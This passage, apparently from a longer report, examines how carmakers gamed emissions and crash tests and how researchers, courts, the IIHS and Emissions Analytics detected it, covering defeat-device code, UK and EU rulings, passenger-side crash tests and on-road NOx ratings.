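Felix Domke, a German security researcher, extracted the software from an engine computer of the kind in his own Volkswagen and read the code. In December 2015 he presented the results with Daniel Lange, a former BMW information technology strategist, at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hackers' conference in Hamburg. Domke found that the software tracked how far the car had travelled since the engine started and compared this with stored curves. If the car stayed close to a curve, the software supplied more urea than it did in ordinary driving.

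In code, the comparison is simple. For each moment t after the start, the software stores a lower and an upper bound on distance, and it assumes a test as long as the distance driven, d, lies between them:

lower(t) ≤ d(t) ≤ upper(t)

A car on the NEDC covers 10.9 km in the cycle's 1,180 seconds. A car on a motorway at 100 km/h would cover about 33 km in that time, so it would leave the permitted band long before the end. The check doesn't need the exact speed for each second, so it allows for small differences between test drivers, but it is still hard to trigger by accident on an ordinary trip.

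After examining one car's software, Domke joined a group from Ruhr University Bochum and the University of California San Diego that wanted to know how widespread the code was. In *How They Did It* (2017), Moritz Contag and colleagues examined about 900 versions of engine software and found a potential defeat device in more than 400 of them, spanning eight years. They got the Volkswagen software from the company's website for repair shops and from car enthusiasts' forums. Both the Volkswagen and the Fiat software they studied ran on engine computers made by Bosch.

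The team learned how Bosch's code was organised from technical documentation that had circulated among people who modify engines. There were too many programs to read by hand, so the team wrote a tool that searched each version for the distance curves and traced what the result of the comparison controlled. Volkswagen's code called the check the "acoustic condition", a name that suggested it dealt with engine noise. The check could hold up to ten test profiles.

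The same researchers found a much cruder method in the Fiat 500X. Its software cut back the regeneration of the car's NOx trap once the engine had been running for 26 minutes and 40 seconds, whether or not the car was being tested. The European test lasts 20 minutes, so a tester who drove the official cycle twice in a row would have had a good chance of catching it.

Examining a few hundred files costs far less than examining a few hundred cars. Code analysis can also find conditions that no tester would have thought to try, and it can show that a jump in emissions results from a deliberate comparison with a test schedule. But it doesn't measure exhaust. The software may contain a check that the car's settings never use, which is why "potential" is the right word for the 400 versions. Even an active check may not change the car's emissions enough to matter, and someone has to drive the car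 to measure the change.

Code that detects a dynamometer can also have an innocent purpose. If the dynamometer turns only the drive wheels, a car's stability control could register a skid and intervene. A car development specialist told Szegedi that Bosch's test detection was originally meant to prevent such malfunctions. So an analyst has to trace the code from the detection to the emission controls, as Contag and colleagues did, before treating the detection as strong evidence of cheating.

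Road tests measure how much NOx a car emits in real driving, and testers can run them on any car they can rent. But they can't show whether high emissions come from software that detects official tests or from a hard climb. Code analysis is better at telling these apart. CARB's repeated cycle fell somewhere between the two methods, since it inferred part of the software's behaviour by changing one condition, without examining the code. In the Volkswagen case, the results from all the methods agreed with one another and with the confession. Later court cases centred on cars for which the results were harder to reconcile.

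### What the courts accepted as proof

About 90,000 owners sued Volkswagen in the first big English case. In 2020 Mr Justice Waksman readily ruled that the software was a defeat device. He held that a program that makes a car pass by running it differently from how it runs on the road is "a fundamental subversion of the test", Auto Express reported.

A far larger case followed, involving around 1.6 million claimants and most of the industry's manufacturers. The first trial on liability opened on 6 October 2025 and examined 20 sample vehicles from Mercedes-Benz, Ford, Peugeot-Citroën, Renault and Nissan. The claimants had much better access than any independent tester described so far. According to the barristers' chambers One Essex Court, the case included a vehicle testing programme and extensive disclosure of documents, followed by ten weeks of factual and expert evidence.

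They nonetheless lost most of it when Lady Justice Cockerill gave judgment on 10 July 2026. The claimants had alleged roughly 40 devices, but only around seven allegedly recognised the test in the way Volkswagen's did, according to the full judgment (High Court, 2026). The rest were settings that controlled a car's emissions well in the test but less well outside it. A typical example is the "thermal window", which keeps emission controls fully active only within a certain range of air temperatures.

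Cockerill held that a device is unlawful only if it senses something about the test, or the limits of the test conditions, and is meant to make the emission controls work better in response. She also required an intention to treat the test differently. Showing that the controls worked less well on the road was not enough, according to the High Court's press summary, *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026). This definition is much narrower than the American one, and a British court applying it would probably allow software that weakens the controls on every long climb.

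Two devices failed even under the narrow definition. One was in a Mercedes and controlled the engine's coolant temperature. A cooler engine produces less NOx. The device operated only when readings such as air temperature, oil temperature and air pressure fell within the range of the NEDC, and it ran on a timer. Constable (2026), the judge managing the case, explains in a later ruling, *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and Others*, that the timer let the device run slightly longer than the official test. Mercedes' engineering expert had no credible explanation for this, and Germany's approval authority had already made findings against the device. Mercedes had removed it in a software update in December 2015.

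The other unlawful device was in two Peugeot-Citroën models. It split the main injection of fuel when seven conditions were met, and these coincided with the motorway section of the NEDC, the hardest part of the test. Cockerill accepted that the device's main purpose was to reduce noise and soot. But because of a timer, it rarely operated in real driving, and in one road test it was active for only one second. She concluded that it was designed to give its best results in the test.

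In both cases the court relied mainly on how the device operated and what it was for. Cockerill also considered how she would have decided under a wider definition, where the claimants would have to prove that a device made the controls less effective. She found that studying a design on paper would usually not prove this without test data, and the tests were themselves difficult to interpret. None of the experts' methods for isolating the effect of one setting on NOx was entirely satisfactory. The West Virginia team had much the same problem when it swapped the Jeep's software and parts.

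The choice of definition greatly affected the outcome. The table compares the two readings using the figures in Constable; the count of cars under the wider reading comes from the claimants.

| | Narrow definition, as decided | Wider definition, as the claimants argued |
|---|---|---|
| Sample cars with an unlawful device | 3 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Devices found unlawful at Renault | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
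| Devices found unlawful at Nissan | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

So nine cars went from lawful to unlawful without any change in the engineering evidence. Even the wider count depended on the judge's definition of normal driving, which covered air temperatures from 3 to 30°C, altitudes up to about 600 metres and no more than 95% of the engine's range of torque and speed. A device that weakened the controls only outside those bounds would still have been lawful.

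Courts in the European Union are stricter. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a thermal window that kept emission controls fully active only between 15 and 33°C and below 1,000 metres. It held that normal use means actual driving conditions across the Union, where temperatures are often below 15°C, and treated the window as a defeat device. British courts are no longer bound by new EU rulings. Cockerill followed an earlier EU judgment on defeat devices but declined to follow parts of the 2022 one, as Solicitor News' *High Court delivers major ruling in 1.6 million-claim diesel emissions battle* (2026) reported. Leigh Day (2026), one of the claimants' law firms, calls the result a significant divergence between Great Britain and much of Europe.

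German courts have also gone further on compensation. In 2023 the Federal Court of Justice held that buyers of cars with an unlawful device can claim 5 to 15% of the purchase price even if the maker was only negligent. Criminal cases have focused on people who knew about the software. In May 2025 a Braunschweig court convicted four former Volkswagen managers and engineers of fraud. Volkswagen has paid more than 32 billion euros over the scandal, according to Gulf News' *Major carmakers escape most dieselgate claims in UK trial*.

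The English judgment may not be final. Cockerill refused the claimants permission to appeal on 8 October 2026, according to Claims Journal's *UK Court Refuses Permission to Appeal in Diesel Emissions Suits Against Carmakers* (2026). They can still apply directly to the Court of Appeal, and their lawyers announced they would in Leigh Day's *Lawyers to appeal Dieselgate trial judgment* (2026). Mercedes and Stellantis, which owns Peugeot and Citroën, were considering appeals on the few allegations they lost, according to Clifford Chance's *"Dieselgate" Group Litigation* (2026).

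Cockerill ruled that buyers can sue over a breach of the emissions rules. The court scheduled a damages trial to start on 26 October 2026, but in August Constable put it on hold for every maker except Mercedes. Mercedes says the drivers suffered no loss, according to Law360's *Mercedes Says It Owes Dieselgate Customers Nothing*.

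## Repeating a crash test on the untested side: the insurers' institute

To prove that engine software gamed a test, someone had to read the code or get an admission from the maker. Crash testers can look for gaming more simply, by crashing another car of the same model on the side the test doesn't cover. In 2016 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) did this with seven small SUVs that had been designed to pass its own driver-side test, and most of them did worse on the passenger's side than on the driver's.

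### Why insurers pay for crash tests

Three associations that represented 80% of the US car insurance market founded IIHS in 1959, according to IIHS's *Who we are*. At first it only supported other organisations' work on highway safety. A decade later it became a research body under William Haddon, a physician who had been the first federal highway safety chief. It opened its crash laboratory in Virginia in 1992, three years before it published its first ratings.

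Insurers still provide all of the institute's funding. IIHS's *Member groups* lists the companies and two industry associations that support it, and no carmaker is among them. IIHS's strategic plan for 2025 to 2029 reports that members accounted for over 92% of US private passenger car premiums at the end of 2024. Schumacher and colleagues put insurers' total contributions over the years at $600 million, including funding for an affiliate that studies insurance claims.

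An insurer collects a premium in advance and pays out when a customer crashes, so it gains when crashes become rarer or less harmful. Competition probably forces insurers to pass some of the savings on to customers as lower premiums. Even so, insurers have no obvious reason to want a dangerous car to look safe, because they would pay for the injuries. If their money biases the institute, the bias is more likely to be towards strict tests than lenient ones.

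The affiliate, the Highway Loss Data Institute, dates from 1972. It collects claims data from companies that cover more than 85% of the US private car insurance market, and publishes the losses for each make and model. These losses provide a check on the laboratory tests, because even a maker that knows exactly how IIHS will crash its car can't choose the crashes its customers will have. A car that does well only in the test should eventually cost insurers more than its rating would suggest.

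Claims data have contradicted common beliefs before. The affiliate found that small cars had higher collision losses, although many people had assumed the losses would be lower because small cars were easier to manoeuvre. It also found that cars with electronic stability control had collision losses 15 to 17% lower, which helped persuade makers to fit it. But claims arrive only after people have bought and crashed the cars, and they depend on who drives them. A total for one model doesn't show which part of the car failed, so finding a weak right side still takes a crash test.

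### How makers learned to pass the small overlap test

IIHS introduced the small overlap test after studying crashes that killed or seriously injured drivers of cars rated good in its older, moderate overlap test. About a quarter of the frontal crashes it studied were small overlap crashes, according to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023). Only about 10% of the first cars tested earned a good rating and 40% earned a poor one, the lowest of the four grades.

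Carmakers quickly redesigned their cars. Mueller, Brethwaite and colleagues (2014), in *Structural design strategies for improved small overlap crashworthiness performance*, identified three strategies in the new designs: reinforcing the compartment where people sit, building fender structures that absorb energy, and adding parts that catch the barrier and push the car sideways. By June 2016, 13 carmakers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of those then earned good ratings.

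But IIHS ran the test only on the driver's side, because every car on the road has a driver and many have no front passenger. So a carmaker could earn a good rating by strengthening only that side.

### Seven SUVs, crashed on the right

IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports crash tests of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings. The institute's engineers moved the barrier to the right side and crashed one of each model, keeping the speed and the amount of overlap the same.

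The table below compares the ratings on the two sides. It also gives the extra intrusion on the passenger's side, which is how much further the crash pushed the car's structure into the space where people sit. The fourth column describes how the structure looked after engineers removed the bumper covers and other outer parts.

| | Driver's side | Passenger's side | Appearance | Extra intrusion on the passenger's side |
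|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | Good | Good | Symmetrical | Slight |
| 2015 Buick Encore | Good | Acceptable | Symmetrical | Almost none |
| 2015 Honda CR-V | Good | Acceptable | Symmetrical | Slight |
| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | Good | Acceptable | Symmetrical | Substantial |
| 2014 Nissan Rogue | Good | Marginal | Asymmetrical | 10 inches (25 cm) |
| 2014 Subaru Forester | Good | Marginal | Symmetrical | Substantial |
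| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | Good | Poor | Asymmetrical | 13 inches (33 cm) |

Only the Tucson performed at a good level on both sides. The RAV4's passenger door opened, which could let someone be thrown out in a real crash, and the Rogue's door hinge pillar tore off completely. Mueller and Nolan (2016) concluded in *Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses* that the lower ratings were mainly due to greater intrusion on the right. Some passenger dummies also recorded higher forces on the leg nearest the door than the driver dummies had in the driver-side tests.

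The Encore lost its good rating for a different reason. Its structure held up almost identically on both sides, but in the right-side crash the driver dummy's head slid between the two front airbags and could have hit the dashboard. So a lower rating on the right didn't always mean the maker had strengthened only the left.

This comparison is easier to interpret than the diesel road tests because IIHS changed little except the side of the car that hit the barrier. It is therefore hard to attribute the larger differences between the two sides to an unusually harsh test.

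Small differences between a car's two sides may have innocent explanations, but these could not plausibly account for differences of 10 or 13 inches. The institute accepted that the differences in the Tucson and the CR-V were small enough to be ordinary variation between crashes. The structures that hold the steering wheel and pedals may also make the driver's side slightly stronger by bracing the footwell. But the Tucson and the Encore have steering wheels and pedals too, and their two sides held up about equally well. Like the clean BMW in the Californian study, these two cars show that a maker could avoid the gap.

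The sample can't show how common the problem was. The New York Times' *Risks Higher for Front-Seat Passengers in Some S.U.V. Crashes, Tests Show* (2016) explains that each SUV came from the first model year with the changes that had earned its good rating. The institute was therefore testing cars that makers had recently altered to do well on the left, and these were the most likely to have a lopsided design. It was also unclear how much the gap mattered for passengers. More than 1,600 right-front passengers died in frontal crashes in 2014, but nobody knew how many of those crashes resembled the test.

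### Why looking under the bumper was not enough

Inspecting the seven cars would have been much cheaper than destroying them, but it would have missed two of the four SUVs with large structural differences between their sides. The RAV4 and the Rogue were the only two that looked asymmetrical, and they had the most intrusion on the passenger's side. The Forester and the CX-5 looked the same on both sides but still had substantially more intrusion on the passenger's side than on the driver's.

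The most common change carmakers made was to strengthen the passenger compartment with a different material or a few extra millimetres of thickness, neither of which an inspector can see. IIHS thought Subaru and Mazda had probably made such changes only on the driver's side. This remained an inference, but the institute's crash tests could show that the right side was weaker without the makers' drawings.

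### The makers had the institute's encouragement

The study found that makers had designed for the test, but it found no sign of illegal cheating. They had not deceived a government test, because the small overlap test is run by IIHS and is stricter than federal safety standards. Toyota made this point in its reply to the results. The RAV4 had earned a poor driver-side rating in 2013, and the company told The New York Times that it had improved that side immediately instead of waiting until it could re-engineer both. It had begun improving both sides of vehicles on its new platforms, starting with the 2016 Prius.

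The institute's chief research officer, David Zuby, confirmed that it had also encouraged makers to begin with the driver's side, after some told it that they could improve more models in the short term by leaving the passenger's side for later. This was reasonable, since fixing the driver's side of two models protects two sets of drivers, while fixing both sides of one model protects one set of drivers and some passengers. But Becky Mueller, who led the study, wanted to remind makers that "the short term doesn't last forever", and by 2016 the test was four years old.

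Car buyers had not agreed to this trade, and Mueller acknowledged that they expect a good rating to apply to both sides. The carmakers had done what the tester wanted, but a buyer who relied on a "good" rating when putting a child or spouse in the passenger seat could still have been misled.

Two more crash tests help explain why makers left the right side weak. IIHS ran the moderate overlap test on the passenger's side of a CR-V and a RAV4, and both performed at a good level. Mueller attributed this to makers designing many models for sale around the world, including in right-hand-drive countries, where testers crash the right side because the driver sits there. Those models therefore needed two strong sides to do well in the moderate overlap test everywhere. Only IIHS ran the small overlap test, so makers had no such incentive to strengthen both sides for it.

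The RAV4 is the better evidence for this, because its right side did well in one test and poorly in the other. But a moderate overlap crash also engages more of the main front structure, which could make it easier to do well on either side. Two cars aren't enough to separate the effect of the incentive from that of the type of crash.

### The version of the truck that nobody planned to test

A year earlier IIHS had found the same kind of gap between two versions of the Ford F-150 pickup. According to its *Test Vehicle Selection* (2021), IIHS usually tests a model's best-selling body style, which it identifies from counts of insurance policies, so a maker can often guess which version will be tested. For the 2015 F-150 it was the crew cab, which has four full doors and had made up half of recent pickups. The extended cab, which has smaller rear doors, had made up another 43%.

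The crew cab earned a good small overlap rating. IIHS had not planned to test the extended cab, but did so after the trade paper Automotive News pointed out that it lacked certain bars on the frame, according to Gardner Business Media's *Ford F-150 Super Cab Scores Poorly in IIHS Safety Test*. These "wheel blockers" deflect the front wheels away from the people inside. IIHS (2015) reported that the crash pushed the extended cab's brake pedals and the floor around them back 10 to 13 inches, and that the truck's overall rating was marginal. Zuby said that Ford had added the parts to the crew cab to earn a good rating and an award, and that leaving them off the extended cab "shortchanges buyers".

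The government's crash ratings did not show the difference. All three versions of the truck, including a regular cab that IIHS never tested, received five stars for front and side protection. Ford added the wheel blockers to the extended cab from the 2016 model year. The change came within about a year of the extra crash test, which was prompted by a journalist who had noticed some missing bars. IIHS's *2018 Ford F-150* shows the extended cab with a good rating.

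### What changed after the institute tested the right side

IIHS warned in 2016 that it might start rating the passenger's side, and did so the next year. Its *Ten out of 13 midsize cars earn good ratings* (2017) gives the first results. Of the other three cars, one was rated acceptable and two marginal. None had a structure as weak as the RAV4's or the Rogue's, and the most common problem was now airbags that didn't reliably protect the passenger's head. To win the institute's top award for 2018, a car needed at least an acceptable passenger-side rating.

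The threat of a rating probably wasn't responsible for all of this. The two sets of results came only 16 months apart, which left little time to redesign a car's structure, and the first set covered SUVs while the second covered midsize cars. Toyota had also planned its new platforms before the 2016 study was published. But Mueller did see an effect on airbags, which in many of the cars seemed designed for the institute's new test and for one the government was considering.

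By 2023 nearly every vehicle the institute tested earned good ratings on both sides. According to IIHS (2025), the institute has combined the two sides into a single small overlap rating since 2024, and in 2025 a car needed a good combined rating to win either of its awards, so doing well on only the left side was no longer enough.

Cars had also improved less in the back seat, where the original moderate overlap test didn't measure protection. That test used a single dummy, in the driver's seat, and every car eventually earned a good rating. According to IIHS's *About our tests*, the institute added a smaller dummy behind the driver in 2022 because protection for people in the rear had fallen behind.

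### Cars from dealers and data from makers

For crash tests at its own laboratory, the institute buys cars from dealers like an ordinary customer. This protects it against golden samples, because a maker can't easily prepare a car without knowing which one the institute will buy. A maker that requests a test outside the regular schedule reimburses the institute for the car, so it can have a car tested sooner without having to supply it.

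The institute bases some ratings on crash tests that carmakers run themselves. Under this procedure, called verification, the maker follows the published protocol and sends IIHS the evidence to assess. The moderate overlap ratings for both F-150 versions came from Ford's data. In 2017 the institute extended verification to the new passenger-side test, because more cars could compete for the award than it had time to crash.

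IIHS's *Verified manufacturer tests* (2024) sets out who could submit what. The table shows the rules for three of the crash tests as of October 2024.

| Could the maker submit its own test? | Side | Small overlap, driver's side | Small overlap, passenger's side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redesign of a model IIHS had rated | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New model from a maker with a record at IIHS | Yes | No | Only after a good result in IIHS's own driver-side test |
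| New model from a maker without a record | No | No | Only after a good result in IIHS's own driver-side test |

The institute trusted makers more if it had tested their cars before, but it accepted no makers' data for headlights or for the newer moderate overlap test, which includes a dummy in the back seat. For other tests, makers had to use a vehicle representative of production and submit video, photographs, intrusion measurements and the full readings from the dummies' sensors. Inventing a result would be hard because the video and the readings have to agree.

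They would do less to reveal a specially strengthened car. The institute's engineers had missed a few extra millimetres of metal even with the Forester in front of them, so a video would be unlikely to expose the same trick. A maker could also crash several cars and send in the best result. The best protection is that IIHS can later buy the model from a dealer and crash it. In its 2017 announcement, IIHS promised "occasional audit tests" of passenger-side results but didn't say how many.

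Outsiders also cannot check a verified rating against the original evidence. Manufacturers submit the detailed data in confidence, and under the 2024 policy the institute destroyed them once it had settled the rating, keeping only summary figures. Confidentiality probably makes companies more willing to take part, but once the data are destroyed, nobody can go back to the readings if a rating later looks wrong.

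IIHS's *Test protocols and technical information* lists a newer version of the policy, dated August 2025. It also provides the test procedures, barrier drawings and rating calculators, so a carmaker can practice the whole evaluation. For a newer whiplash test, carmakers can also submit computer simulation data.

### Whether better ratings mean fewer deaths

The ratings matter because they are linked to survival in real crashes. The institute's analysis of 14 years of crashes found that drivers of cars rated good in the original moderate overlap test were 46% less likely to die in a head-on crash with a similar vehicle than drivers of cars rated poor.

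The figure for the small overlap test is lower. Researchers at IIHS matched ratings to frontal crashes between 2012 and 2020 and compared driver deaths per police-reported crash, adjusting for vehicle type, vehicle weight and who was driving. Drivers of vehicles rated good had a 12% lower risk of death than drivers of vehicles rated poor. The risk was 11% lower for vehicles rated acceptable and 5% lower for those rated marginal. Risk fell with each better rating, but the top two ratings barely differed.

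Federal crash records don't identify small overlap crashes, so the researchers had to include every kind of frontal crash. This could hide a larger effect. Suppose that small overlap crashes cause a quarter of driver deaths in frontal crashes, and that a good rating helps only in those:

0.12 ÷ 0.25 = 0.48

A good rating would then cut deaths in small overlap crashes by about half. This estimate is rough, because the quarter comes from a study of a narrower group of cars and a stronger structure may also help in other crashes.

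Schumacher and colleagues tried to estimate the lives saved by all the institute's original front, side and roof tests. For each test they calculated its effectiveness, E, by comparing deaths per registered vehicle in cars with good ratings and in those with any lower rating. They then asked how many more people would have died if the share of good cars had never risen:

lives saved in a year = D × E × (G − G₀) ÷ (1 − E × G)

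Here D is the number of deaths that year, G is the share of rated cars with a good rating, and G₀ is that share when the test began. With 1,000 deaths, an effectiveness of 20% and a rise in good ratings from 10% to 80% of cars, the formula gives 1,000 × 0.2 × 0.7 ÷ 0.84, or about 167 lives.

The total for 1999 to 2024 came to 48,352 lives. Because people in cars with worse ratings wore seat belts less often, the researchers calculated belted and unbelted deaths separately, which lowered the total from 52,937. They did not adjust for driver age or car weight, though most of their results were close to those of earlier studies that did. Federal standards and government ratings were also pushing makers towards safer cars during those years. The researchers limited the analysis to cars with certain safety features to reduce the influence of those standards and ratings on the estimate, but couldn't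 remove it.

The passenger-side test accounts for just 185 of those lives. The test is recent, and the passenger seat is often empty. Its estimated effectiveness was 3% for people wearing seat belts and 16% for people without them, and no published study has tested its effectiveness separately. The estimate seems to have counted deaths among everyone in the front row, including drivers, who benefit less from a stronger right side. So the evidence that correcting the imbalance saved lives is much weaker than the evidence that the imbalance existed.

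The institute's own staff produced all these estimates, and the institute has an interest in showing that its ratings work. The deaths come from a government census of fatal crashes, so the researchers couldn't choose which deaths to count. But they drew the ratings from an internal database and identified the cars with the affiliate's proprietary software, which would make the work harder for an outsider to repeat.

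### Tesla's complaint about the insurers

In July 2017 the Tesla Model S earned an acceptable rating in the small overlap test, one grade below the top. Fortune (2017) reported that the seat belt had let the driver dummy's head hit the steering wheel through the airbag. Tesla replied that IIHS and other private industry groups had "methods and motivations that suit their own subjective purposes", and called the government's tests more objective. Green Car Reports (2017) answered that the institute's purpose was fairly clear: safer cars and fewer injuries.

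Tesla had a point about motives in general, because the institute isn't a neutral observer of the car industry. It campaigned for decades for mandatory airbags, and its strategic plan includes working with advocacy groups to influence policy and makes keeping its member insurers a priority. A new test that most cars fail also attracts more attention than an old one they all pass. But none of this gives insurers a reason to mark down Tesla in particular, and the company's quoted statement didn't identify any error in the test.

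The complaint about method deserves more attention, because a single crash can put a car on the wrong side of a boundary between grades. IIHS had crashed two Model S cars, and the structure earned a good rating in the first crash and an acceptable one in the second, according to SlashGear's *As Tesla Protests, What Exactly Is IIHS' Small Overlap Front Test?*. The institute combined the two into an acceptable rating. This variation is also a reason not to make much of the CR-V's drop from good to acceptable in 2016, but it does little to explain the RAV4's fall from the highest grade to the lowest.

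## Measuring many models: commercial emissions testers

IIHS can test only a limited number of models because each crash test destroys a car. Exhaust testing leaves the car undamaged, so a company with a few sets of PEMS can measure hundreds of models a year. Nick Molden founded such a company, Emissions Analytics, in Britain in 2011. In April 2016 it began publishing free ratings of cars' on-road NOx emissions, starting with over 440 ratings (Emissions Analytics, *New EQUA Index reveals true pollutant emissions for car buyers*). Molden's *The EQUA Index and use of PEMS for optimal market information* (2018) reports that more than 2,000 cars had been tested, compared with the West Virginia team's three.

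Molden began with fuel economy because motorists and car journalists had noticed that cars used more fuel than the official figures indicated (Lofthouse, 2018, *The topsy-turvy world of air quality*). The company measured NOx on the same drives that produced fuel economy figures for magazines, so it already had years of data when the Volkswagen scandal broke.

### From a drive to a grade

The company's technicians connect a PEMS to the tailpipe and drive the car on public roads. The equipment adds about 100 kg to the car and records NOx and other gases once a second, along with the car's speed and altitude. In *Euro 7 and beyond*, Molden describes a standard route with equal shares of urban, rural and motorway driving and speeds of up to 110 km/h. The technicians warm the car up first and leave it in the maker's default settings.

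As in the Californian study, the result is the total NOx divided by the distance. The company turns this into a grade from A to H. The grades' upper boundaries mostly match successive European limits for diesel cars. Carbuyer's *Petrol outperfoms diesel in new real-world emissions index* gives the three lowest grades as multiples of the Euro 6 limit, 0.08 g/km, and the table converts them. The last column shows how many of the first 62 Euro 6 diesels got each grade, according to Motoring Research's *New EQUA 'NCAP for NOx emissions' test ranks real-world car pollution*.

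| Grade | NOx on the road (g/km) | Equivalent to | Euro 6 diesels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | up to 0.08 | Euro 6 limit | 7 |
| B | up to 0.12 | 1.5 times the Euro 6 limit | 3 |
| C | up to 0.18 | Euro 5 limit | 9 |
| D | up to 0.25 | Euro 4 limit | 13 |
| E | up to 0.50 | Euro 3 limit | 20 |
| F | up to about 0.64 | 6 to 8 times the Euro 6 limit | 5 |
| G | up to about 0.96 | 8 to 12 times the Euro 6 limit | 2 |
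| H | above about 0.96 | more than 12 times the Euro 6 limit | 3 |

In October 2017 the company added an A+ rating for cars that emitted no more than 0.06 g/km. Europe's new official road test allowed up to 0.168 g/km until 2021.

A single grade can hide differences between parts of the route. Suppose each type of driving makes up a third of the distance, and a car emits 0.15 g/km in town, 0.05 on country roads and 0.04 on the motorway:

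(0.15 + 0.05 + 0.04) ÷ 3 = 0.08 g/km

The car would earn an A even though it emitted nearly twice the limit in town, where the most people breathe its exhaust. Starting the test with a warm engine also understates the emissions of cars that mostly make short trips. In the company's tests of Euro 6 diesels, NOx during a cold start averaged 2.8 times the figure for the whole warm route.

### What three cars could not show

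In California, the evidence that low NOx was feasible came from one BMW. In the first EQUA ratings, seven Euro 6 diesels earned an A, as did 41 of the 45 Euro 6 petrol cars, so the instruments and the route didn't systematically exaggerate NOx.

A large sample can also test explanations that sound plausible for a single car. According to Emissions Analytics' *4x4s come clean in latest EQUA Air Quality NOX ratings*, cars rated A had the same average engine size as cars rated H, which is evidence against the idea that big engines are bound to be dirtier. Another explanation is that the average driver is too aggressive. The company and Imperial College London put measurements from 21 cars into a simplified, diesel-only traffic simulation and found that smoother driving by automated cars could cut NOx by about 20% in congested traffic. The average diesel in the database emitted about five times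 the limit, so a 20% cut would still leave it at about four times the limit.

The newest cars weren't always the cleanest either. A 2016 Nissan Qashqai approved to Euro 6 emitted more than five times as much NOx as a 2009 Skoda Octavia approved to the much looser Euro 4. A city that banned diesels by age could therefore ban the Skoda and still allow the Nissan. In October 2017 the Mayor of London launched an online checker that used the company's data to show buyers how emissions differed between cars.

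The company also had enough tests to look for patterns across makers. In a newsletter collected with *Electric vehicles now rated by EQUA Index*, Molden compared tests run above and below 18°C to look for thermal windows, the settings that reduce emission controls in cold weather. Euro 5 diesels from seven makers had clearly higher NOx below 18°C. The average temperature in Britain is about 9°C, so the higher emissions could affect much of the year's driving. Euro 6 cars showed no statistically significant difference, because a few very high emitters dominated the averages.

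This is useful evidence that the problem extended beyond Volkswagen, but the newsletter didn't name the seven makers. The comparison was also between groups of tests, so the cars tested in cold weather may have differed in other ways from those tested in warm weather. Driving the same cars at both temperatures would better show whether the cold caused the difference.

The Volkswagen group made six of the seven Euro 6 diesels rated A, and BMW made the other. Molden told Autocar, "Their current diesels are the cleanest on the market" (Moss, 2016, *Volkswagen stars in real-world NOx emissions tests*). That was true on average but not of every model. A small diesel Polo earned an F, and an Audi A8 no longer on sale was one of the three cars rated H.

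### Selling data to carmakers

Emissions Analytics funds the EQUA Index itself and makes money by testing products for clients and selling subscriptions to its database. Its clients include carmakers and their suppliers, fuel and chemical companies, vehicle fleet operators, regulators, researchers and consumer media. Carmakers use the database to compare their cars with competitors'.

A tester that a carmaker pays to rate its cars may lose the customer if it gives a bad grade. Selling carmakers data about their competitors gives the company a reason to be accurate, because these buyers want correct numbers. If it flattered one maker's cars, the database would be less useful to all its other subscribers.

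A large customer could still threaten to cancel its subscription after a bad result, and Molden's slides list the types of client but not how much each pays. The company also offers confidential testing for product development, so it could discover a problem with a car and be unable to publish it.

Molden told Lofthouse that he was "in the pocket of no one". The 2016 announcement supports this claim with three safeguards: the company publishes its ratings openly, keeps the programme separate from the makers' certification tests, and has an advisory board with members from three British universities and the ICCT. The board reviewed the test and rating method, which is more outside scrutiny than a private company has to accept. But the company made its technical document available only on request, and the announcement didn't explain how it obtained the cars, so readers couldn't rule out golden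 samples.

The company's website carried thanks from Volkswagen for showing that its cars were not as dirty as everyone thought. The company also published low grades for the Polo and the A8, which it could have left out, so it is less likely that it was favouring a customer.

### Fiat and Ford question the test

The Fiat 500X also got an H, and a 1.0-litre Ford Focus got an E, the worst grade of any petrol car. A Fiat spokesman told Autocar that Emissions Analytics had devised the test itself. He said Fiat didn't know how the company had run the test or whether it was repeatable, and he thought it unfair to judge Fiat on one result. Ford also asked whether the test was repeatable, and the British carmakers' trade association said the robustness or methodology of such tests was unclear.

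Repeatability was a reasonable concern, especially for cars with middling grades. Molden estimates that PEMS instruments are typically accurate to within 2 or 3%, in Envirotech Online's *CWA 17379 and the Future of On-Road Emissions Testing*, and attributes more of the variation to conditions such as the weather. A diesel cleaning its soot filter can vary much more. In the company's own tests, NOx during a cleaning averaged 3.3 times its normal level. If a car normally emits 0.15 g/km and the cleaning lasts for a third of the route, the result is:

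(0.15 + 0.15 + 3.3 × 0.15) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.27 g/km

The car would fall from a C to an E unless the technicians noticed the cleaning and repeated the drive.

Ford's question gained force two months after the E, when Emissions Analytics gave an A to the current Focus with a 1.0-litre engine and a manual gearbox, according to its *Downsized and supersized engines hit A grade in EQUA Air Quality Index* (2016). The two cars had engines of the same size and power, but their grades imply at least a threefold difference in NOx. The grades alone can't show whether Ford changed the car, the first one had a fault, or the test wasn't repeatable.

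Fiat's result is much harder to explain away. The 500X emitted 14 times the limit, according to Emissions Analytics. A filter cleaning would typically account for a factor of only about three, even if it lasted the whole drive. Contag and his colleagues later found a timer in the 500X's software, which plausibly explains why the car could pass the short official test and do so badly on a longer drive.

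### A published method for old diesels

In January 2019 the European standards body CEN published a method that went some way towards answering Fiat and Ford. It is called CWA 17379, and its title is CEN's *General guideline on real drive test methodology for compiling comparable emission data* (2019). It covers only NOx from diesel cars in urban driving, and only non-hybrid cars that makers had sold before Europe introduced its official road test. Emissions Analytics' *CEN CWA 17379 New standardised method for comparable real-world emissions data collection* summarises the requirements:

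- each trip must be at least 10 km long, with an average speed of 20 to 40 km/h;
- the air temperature must be between 10 and 20°C;
- acceleration, gradient and altitude must stay within set limits;
- a result needs at least five valid trips, from at least three tests on at least two cars of the same type.

Testing a second car addresses Fiat's complaint about a single result, because if one car is faulty, the two cars' results should differ. Another laboratory can also follow the same procedure and compare its results.

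But the method is voluntary, and it didn't validate the EQUA ratings from 2016, which used a different route. It also wasn't entirely independent of Emissions Analytics, which started the process and whose chief executive chaired the workshop that wrote the method. More than 40 experts took part, including some from carmakers, campaign groups and the European Commission, so the company couldn't write the rules alone.

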